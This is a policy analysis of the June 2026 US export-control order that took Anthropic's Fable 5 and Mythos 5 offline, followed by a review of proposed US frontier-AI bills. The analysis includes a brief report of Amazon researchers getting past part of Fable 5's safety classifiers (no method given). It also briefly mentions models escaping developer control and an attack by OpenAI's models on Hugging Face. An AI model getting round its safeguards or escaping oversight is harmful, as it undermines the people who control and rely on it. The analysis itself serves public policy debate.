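The Commerce Department's testing centre cannot keep a model off the market, but in June 2026 another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), did. BIS runs US export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods and technologies abroad. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed such a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

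This was a licensing requirement in the strict sense. It lasted 18 days, and the government ended it without announcing that it had granted any licences.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. Since April, Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the new models came out.

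On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

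Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round part of Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy brought it up on a call about something else. A source in Cai and Haslett's Politico story, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026), says that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

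Senior officials met on the morning of Friday 12 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the safeguards in three calls with officials including Bessent, Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline, though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

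Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He did not relax the controls on Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

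On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### Two accounts of the weakness

The administration considered the weakness serious. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

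In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the finding as narrow and said Amazon's method had turned up a small number of minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that the most serious result in Amazon's report was a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

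Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic's account is better supported, because the company named the models it compared and others can repeat the comparison. The administration has offered conclusions but no test results. Still, Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have been worried about more than this one finding. Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy raised the alarm. If one team could get past part of the safeguards that quickly, a more determined group might have found a worse gap. Anthropic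 expects someone will eventually find a universal method of bypassing the safeguards, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, although thousands of hours of testing before the launch had not produced one.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's sources stress the 90-minute deadline and the lack of detail. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but announced this only on 30 June, and nobody could have trained and tested such a classifier in 90 minutes. So Anthropic could have complied on the Friday only by withdrawing the models, which Amodei would not do voluntarily.

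### How the letter worked

Under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS normally publishes a list of the items it controls. A company checks whether its product is on the list and applies for a licence if it needs one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review the application.

BIS can bypass the list by privately telling one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without a public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters often preceded a public rule and concerned particular buyers who might be involved in making weapons of mass destruction, whereas the Anthropic letter covered every foreign buyer.

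Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that worries about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the restriction covers every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose, including people who are not plausible military-intelligence users, such as a Canadian who writes software for lawyers. The law firm knows of no precedent for using the military-intelligence concern this broadly.

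The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it fits a new AI model better. But the same section requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies such a technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

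The order applied inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A British engineer on a temporary visa would therefore have needed a licence to use Fable 5, but a Chinese citizen with a green card would not.

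### Is using a model online an export?

Anthropic's users sent text to its servers and got text back, but never received the model's weights. The order could apply to ordinary users only if the department treated this exchange as an export or a release of technology.

The table shows how much this extended the rules. In it, the hypothetical developer Tarn AI has a model whose weights are a controlled technology and has received the same letter as Anthropic.

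| Event | Usual reading of the rules | Under the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn copies the weights to a server in Toronto | Export | Licence needed |
| A Canadian engineer opens the weights in Tarn's California office | Deemed export to Canada | Licence needed |
| A Canadian in Toronto asks the model a question | Not an export | Licence needed |
| A Canadian visiting California asks the same question | Not a deemed export | Licence needed |
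| An American asks it and emails the answer to Toronto | Depends on whether the answer itself is controlled | No licence needed to use the model |

BIS's past statements support the usual reading. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if BIS already had that power.

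Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a great deal of effort. The department might reply that a foreign laboratory can train a copy on the model's answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. But if the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's replies one.

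The government has a better argument that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so working code for an attack might qualify. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought this definition arguably covers some of a model's outputs. On that theory, however, the department should have restricted the dangerous answers. The letter instead restricted the models as a whole, although most people were asking Fable 5 for help with spreadsheets or ordinary code.

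Lawyers disagreed about whether the order would survive in court. Rozenshtein found the legal authority for it plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Bullock's view seems closer to the text of the regulations, but judges often defer to the government on national security, so a court might still have upheld the order.

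### Legion's lawsuit

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a small American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion was an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model, and reports its argument that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials, which another federal law protects from certain controls.

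Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", because competitors would keep improving while its engineers lacked their main tool. The claim looks exaggerated, since Anthropic's older models still worked. But Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also had a broader reason for suing: the government could do the same to OpenAI or anyone else.

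The case ended within about two weeks. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The government had rescinded the order, so there was little left for a judge to stop. No adverse ruling therefore prevents the department from using the same theory again. The next company to receive a letter will face a similar choice between negotiating, which took Anthropic 18 days, and suing, which could take much longer.

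### Scope by nationality

The administration was worried about what the models could do, but the letter based the licence requirement on who was using them, so a hospital in Japan that wanted to protect its network needed a licence and an American criminal did not. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order cut off allies who had been using Mythos for defence, and that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

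Nationality is also hard to check online. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people open accounts with an email address and can disguise their location with commercial software. Anthropic could perhaps have asked hundreds of millions of users for passports if it had been given more time, but it could not have done so in one evening.

Business customers would have had trouble too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to look for every internal tool, sales platform or automated agent that might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. Suppose a bank in Chicago has 2,000 programmers, 150 of them on temporary visas, and its coding tool automatically chooses the newest Claude model. The bank would have to connect its personnel records to the tool and keep them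 up to date, or stop using the model altogether.

The worldwide shutdown addressed the administration's concern better than the letter's wording did, because it also stopped American attackers. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that had verified everyone's nationality could have kept serving the whole American public with the weakness still in place.

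The order relied on a capability threshold that the government did not publish. An administration official told Axios that other models did not "surpass the bar that Mythos set", and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. Tarn could not have worked out where that level was. The explanation also does not quite fit the facts, because a weakness in Fable 5 triggered the order, and according to Anthropic, weaker models without any restrictions could do everything in Amazon's report.

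The order went further than most of the American bills by covering internal use, since Anthropic's foreign employees needed permission too. But this restriction was unhelpful because it did not apply to American employees and, as Rozenshtein noted, might bar some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

### No stated way to comply

Anthropic knew how to apply for a licence but not what an application had to prove. HEAL Security reports that Lutnick's letter directed the company to apply through BIS's ordinary online portal and mention the letter in the "Additional Information" field. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

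The standard seems to have changed during the negotiations. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer can provide these, so the demand would have amounted to a permanent ban. Two weeks later Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for the listed organisations, and four days after that he released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocks one method almost all the time. The outcome was sensible, but other companies could not tell from it how good their safeguards have to be.

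The four members of Congress asked for this information. Their twelve questions included which criteria would lead the department to rescind the requirement, which would justify a licence, who would decide, and whether officials had tested all models against the same standard. They asked for answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic.

The withdrawal came with conditions. In a letter of 30 June seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity. Sobhan lists a third commitment, to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

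Only the reporting commitment comes close to something an outsider could check, but the published accounts give no deadline for reporting and don't define malicious activity. In practice, Anthropic exchanged a formal licence requirement for an informal one that also covers models it has not built yet. CNA reported Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". About a week later, a White House official insisted that OpenAI needed no permission to release GPT-5.6.

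Anthropic acknowledges that there was no agreed framework for scoring bypasses, and has since proposed one. Its four criteria are how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on added ability, because eight other models could produce the same result. A scale written by developers needs scrutiny from others, but even a rough one could have helped officials and the company argue about the same thing on 12 June.

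### Who assessed the models

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on the basis of a phone call and said the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department was responsible for this work, and named the testing centre.

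But the centre's tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Anthropic reports that researchers from the centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre has not published its own assessment. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the office that Kessler named as the source of technical advice thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. The NSA may have reached a different conclusion, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but nobody outside the government can tell how officials weighed the two views.

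BIS was meanwhile asking Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, an increase of 91.5% (Sheppard Mullin, *More Guards, No Guides*, 2026). Most of the increase was for enforcement. In his written testimony, Kessler asked to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The unit that handles licensing would get $11.7 million and 38 positions for engineers and technical experts, along with $20 million for investigations that lead to tariffs.

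The bureau thus wanted about 15 times as much new money for enforcement as for technical expertise. Even the 38 experts would mainly support enforcement cases, and Sheppard Mullin found nothing in the request about the backlog of licence applications or better guidance for companies. This split may be reasonable for an agency that chases smugglers of computer chips, but an agency that licensed frontier models would need more new money for expertise than for enforcement, because it would have little trouble finding the handful of well-known companies and much more trouble judging their models.

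### Government by letter

Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said that no such review was required. State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. Restricting the two models worldwide therefore required less formal review than licensing one Canadian to use them would have.

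Other agencies took part informally. Bessent and Cairncross were on the calls, and the NSA had seen Amazon's findings. Informal participation is better than one official acting alone, but it leaves no record of who agreed or on what evidence.

Members of both parties objected at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters rather than open rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He expected more rules on frontier models eventually, and pointed to the voluntary review in Trump's June executive order as the current framework.

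When the Democrat Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. This is probably true, and it puts pressure on companies to take part in the voluntary review.

### The arguments for and against

The case for the order rests mainly on speed. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, explains in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials believe foreigners could unlock a model's hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Waiting two weeks could let someone break into a bank or a power company, a greater harm than the work customers would lose if a two-week suspension proved mistaken.

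Officials also had good reason to take the warning seriously. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and would lose money if Anthropic's models failed. Amazon also had the staff to test the model properly, several other companies called too, and the NSA did not dismiss the findings. The administration says it then spent hours asking Anthropic to act voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

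The order worked in the narrow sense that both models were offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. That speed was possible only because Anthropic had not published the weights. The order required no new agency, and Anthropic ended up with a safeguard against the reported method. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not have given officials the power to force a model offline after a bad test result.

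These arguments justify a short suspension more easily than an 18-day one. By the end of the first weekend, Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington and could compare Fable 5 with other public models. If those models could do the same things, the suspension protected very little. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of frontier models from all laboratories, but the government restricted only Anthropic's.

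R Street argues that the order was also the mandatory approval that Trump's executive order had ruled out on 2 June. This is legally wrong, because the executive order left existing export powers in place, but it is a fair description of what happened to companies. A developer that read the executive order that day would have had no reason to expect a licence requirement on 12 June.

Many critics suspected a political motive. In February the administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the export order was connected to this dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Courts have disagreed about the earlier dispute. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures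 against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that a federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, but Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case. Neither ruling establishes why Lutnick acted in June. Without published criteria, an honest official could not have shown that the order was impartial, and a vindictive one would not have had to justify it against any standard.

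### Which faults a statute would have cured

In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later circulated its own draft bill. Rozenshtein also thought that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government wants to switch models on and off.

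A statute authorising an official to suspend a frontier model would have settled the dispute about exports, because nobody would have needed to decide whether a chatbot's reply in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada. Congress could define the statute's scope by what a model can do, so that the same rule applied to every developer and to both American and foreign users.

The procedure would also be easy to improve. Suppose a law let officials suspend a model immediately for 14 days, but required them to send the company written reasons within two days and required tests of the model and its closest competitors before any extension. Lutnick could still have acted on the evening of 12 June. Anthropic would have had his reasons by the 14th, and the suspension would have ended on the 26th unless the tests supported extending it. If eight other models had produced the same result, he would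 have had to explain why only Fable 5 was dangerous. Anthropic could have challenged his explanation in court, and the judge would have had to rule soon enough for the decision to matter.

BIS could have made some of these improvements without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features of concern, it could publish a control using a temporary category on its list. Other developers would then at least know the threshold. Just Security proposed public guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same problem.

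The technical standard is a harder problem. Before June 2026 there was no accepted measure of how serious a bypass is, so Congress could not have written one into a statute. It would have had to leave the measure to an agency, and a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" would be no clearer in a statute than it was in Lutnick's letter. A law also would not have supplied the people to run the tests. Comparing Fable 5 with eight other models in two weeks would have taken several teams of evaluators, and at its regular funding the testing centre could probably have spared only one team.

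## Bills that rely on outside evaluators and the courts

In the months after the government forced two Anthropic models offline, members of Congress and Anthropic drafted laws on when an official or a judge may stop a frontier model. The two most detailed drafts leave most of the technical work to outside evaluators hired by the developers, so the government would not need the hundreds of experts that the US testing centre cannot afford. Both drafts would let a company release a model without asking anyone, so neither is a licence for developers. The government would have to show that a model was dangerous before stopping it.

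### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, as Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill is separate from the 269-page discussion draft that the same members released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that it would have authorised funding for the testing centre. The July bill authorises no funding for the centre. It overrides state rules on only three subjects (risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting),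 but with no end date.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training as well as the original run. Tarn AI's total of 1.03 × 10^26 would therefore bring it under the law, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill did not settle whether Tarn AI would be covered. A developer's duties depend on its size over the previous 36 months.

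| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Report on each new model at release, report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register, summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed evaluator |

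A company moves up a tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that spent $12 billion on a very capable model but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. If it also kept the model in-house, its only routine duty would be to report incidents. This gap matters because investors sometimes fund a laboratory for years before it sells anything.

The Commerce Department could raise any of these thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a vote of Congress for a change in either direction.

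A large developer's published framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. Each year an outside auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. With every new model, a developer of any size must publish the intended uses, the restrictions and the results of its risk assessments. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and send the government an unredacted copy.

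Large developers may not build or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the statement has to give only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds to reject an accurate one.

### How evaluators get their licences

The bill does create a licence for evaluators, which it calls independent verification organisations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licence. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it will keep them current, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

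Under the bill's definition of that phrase, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill does not specify how to count the benefits or whether they include profits, so two honest evaluators could agree about a model's dangers and still disagree about whether the precautions are acceptable.

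Evaluation and audit methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the evaluations and third-party audits in a similar plan from OpenAI rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act makes each applicant propose its own methods and requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. This is sensible while the science is changing, but the official who reviews the first plans will have little to compare them with.

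A licensed evaluator reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot soften the findings first. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the findings, and the evaluator has another seven to judge whether the response is adequate. If new information invalidates an earlier report, the evaluator must say so within seven days. These requirements cover internal use as well as public release.

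The bill sets no penalty for ignoring a recommended fix, although later regulations might make some fixes compulsory. A developer that refused the evaluator access or withheld a required report would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The penalty for operating without a current registration would be $10,000 a day, which is negligible for a company with billions in revenue.

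Evaluators would be largely immune from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". This immunity may be necessary to attract firms to the work, since no insurer would readily cover a catastrophe. But it removes the main incentive for evaluators to be careful, other than the risk of losing their licence.

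The system would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the rules. If the first evaluator with spare capacity got its licence on 1 December 2027, the largest developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire an evaluator, and the first regular report might not arrive until June 2029.

The bill also provides no money for most of this work. Registration fees would pay for registration, but not for licensing evaluators, reading incident reports or preparing emergency orders. Congress could fund these in its annual spending bills, as it does for many programmes. Until it did, the Under Secretary might have very few staff to carry out broad duties.

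### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could stop a model without going to court if the Secretary finds that its development, release or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

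In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without warning the company. The order would take effect on delivery and last at most 45 days. The company could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new written finding.

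Anthropic would have known much more under this procedure than it did in June. An order must describe the source of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any corrective action that would remove the risk. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days and publish final orders. Breaking an order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for a wilful violation.

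However, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for 45 days without judicial review, more than twice as long as the June shutdown lasted. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer. When reviewing a final order, a judge would consider only whether it was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether it was correct.

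The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not have prevented the June letter, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a different ground, the danger of use by foreign military intelligence.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would do little to stop others who had already downloaded published weights from using them.

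### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic showed a draft of its AEGIS Act to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it in October 2026. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and hire independent evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would not need a licence, so officials could not turn away an incompetent one.

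The draft follows Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which recommends covering companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A laboratory with no sales would therefore be covered if it passed the compute threshold and spent enough on research.

An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, including its internal use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the same harm limits as the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.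 The law firm adds that, judging by the incidents that leading developers have disclosed, AI has not yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

To win a suspension in court, the department would also need to show in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to its view, according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft also requires the judge to consider the harm to the developer from a suspension, but does not mention the harm to the public from leaving the model running.

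### The Senate draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes as a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Senate aide and a lobbyist said the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions, which would move part of the burden of proof to the developer. The senators had not published a text as of September, so it is unclear what a company would have to show.

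The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require a way to shut down the most powerful models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a working switch would pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order up to $20 million. The cybersecurity agency CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so Congress would vote on the shutdown power before anyone had decided when officials could use it.

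### A 5% chance of a $2 billion attack

Suppose Tarn has grown large enough to need an evaluator, and the evaluator concludes that Tarn's newest model has a 5% chance of enabling a $2 billion cyberattack within a year. The expected loss is $100 million. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of an attack is about 0.4% in the next 30 days and 0.6% in the next 45.

Two billion dollars is above the limit in both detailed drafts, but the FRONTIER Act counts only lost or damaged property. If $1.2 billion of the total were sales and wages lost while computers were down, Tarn could argue that the attack fell below the Act's limit.

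It is harder to say whether the risk is "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a present risk of a future attack. Tarn's model is already in use, so a 5% chance of an attack next winter would qualify. Tarn's lawyers would reply that every existing risk is present, so this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant. The literal reading is closer to the text, but a judge might well hesitate to let a Secretary shut down a major product on that basis.

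American workplace-safety law has a more useful definition of imminent danger: one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. For Tarn, the result would depend on how long a repair takes. If Tarn could install better safeguards in three weeks, the chance of an attack in the meantime would be about 0.3%, and the normal procedure would probably be enough. If nobody knew how to fix the model, the full 5% chance of an attack would count.

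| Proposal | Is the risk imminent? | Who has to prove what | Fastest halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Arguably | The Secretary, with "adequate evidence" if Tarn asks for a hearing | The day the Secretary decides |
| AEGIS draft | Probably not | The Commerce Department, which must persuade a judge that nothing milder would work | Probably several days |
| Senate draft | Unknown | Tarn may have to show reasonable precautions | Unknown |
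| AI Kill Switch Act | Depends on CISA's rules | Depends on CISA's rules | Unknown |

Under Anthropic's draft, Tarn could offer to block all hacking requests from unverified users, and the department would have to explain why that was not enough. The judge would also see a 95% chance that nothing would happen all year, but a certain loss of revenue for Tarn. Strictly, the department should have to prove only that the 5% risk exists, not that an attack is likely, but the instruction to weigh the developer's losses makes it easy to confuse the two.

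Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours only if the model fails the cost-benefit test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If Tarn's customers save $3 billion a year with the model, the benefits are 30 times the expected loss from the attack, so the evaluator could find the precautions acceptable and have no duty to refer the model. The Secretary could still act alone, without weighing benefits, but might first read about the 5% in a report up to six months later, when half the danger would have passed or the attack would have happened.

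The 5% is also only a judgement. Another evaluator might estimate 0.5%, and there is no record of similar attacks to check either figure against. If developers choose their evaluators, Tarn has a reason to prefer an evaluator who tends to give lower estimates.

A fixed harm limit can also exclude models with high expected losses. A model with a 50% chance of causing a $900 million loss has an expected loss of $450 million, more than four times that of Tarn's model, but falls outside both drafts. CSIS found that all the American bills it compared define catastrophic risk by limits of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz points out that the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face fell far below these limits.

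The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this by requiring developers to report incidents even when nobody is hurt. They have 72 hours to report any loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, but notes that the government could still act only on large events. An escape from a test might still justify an order if officials could show that the next one would probably be much worse.

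### Critics of Anthropic's draft, and the company's reply

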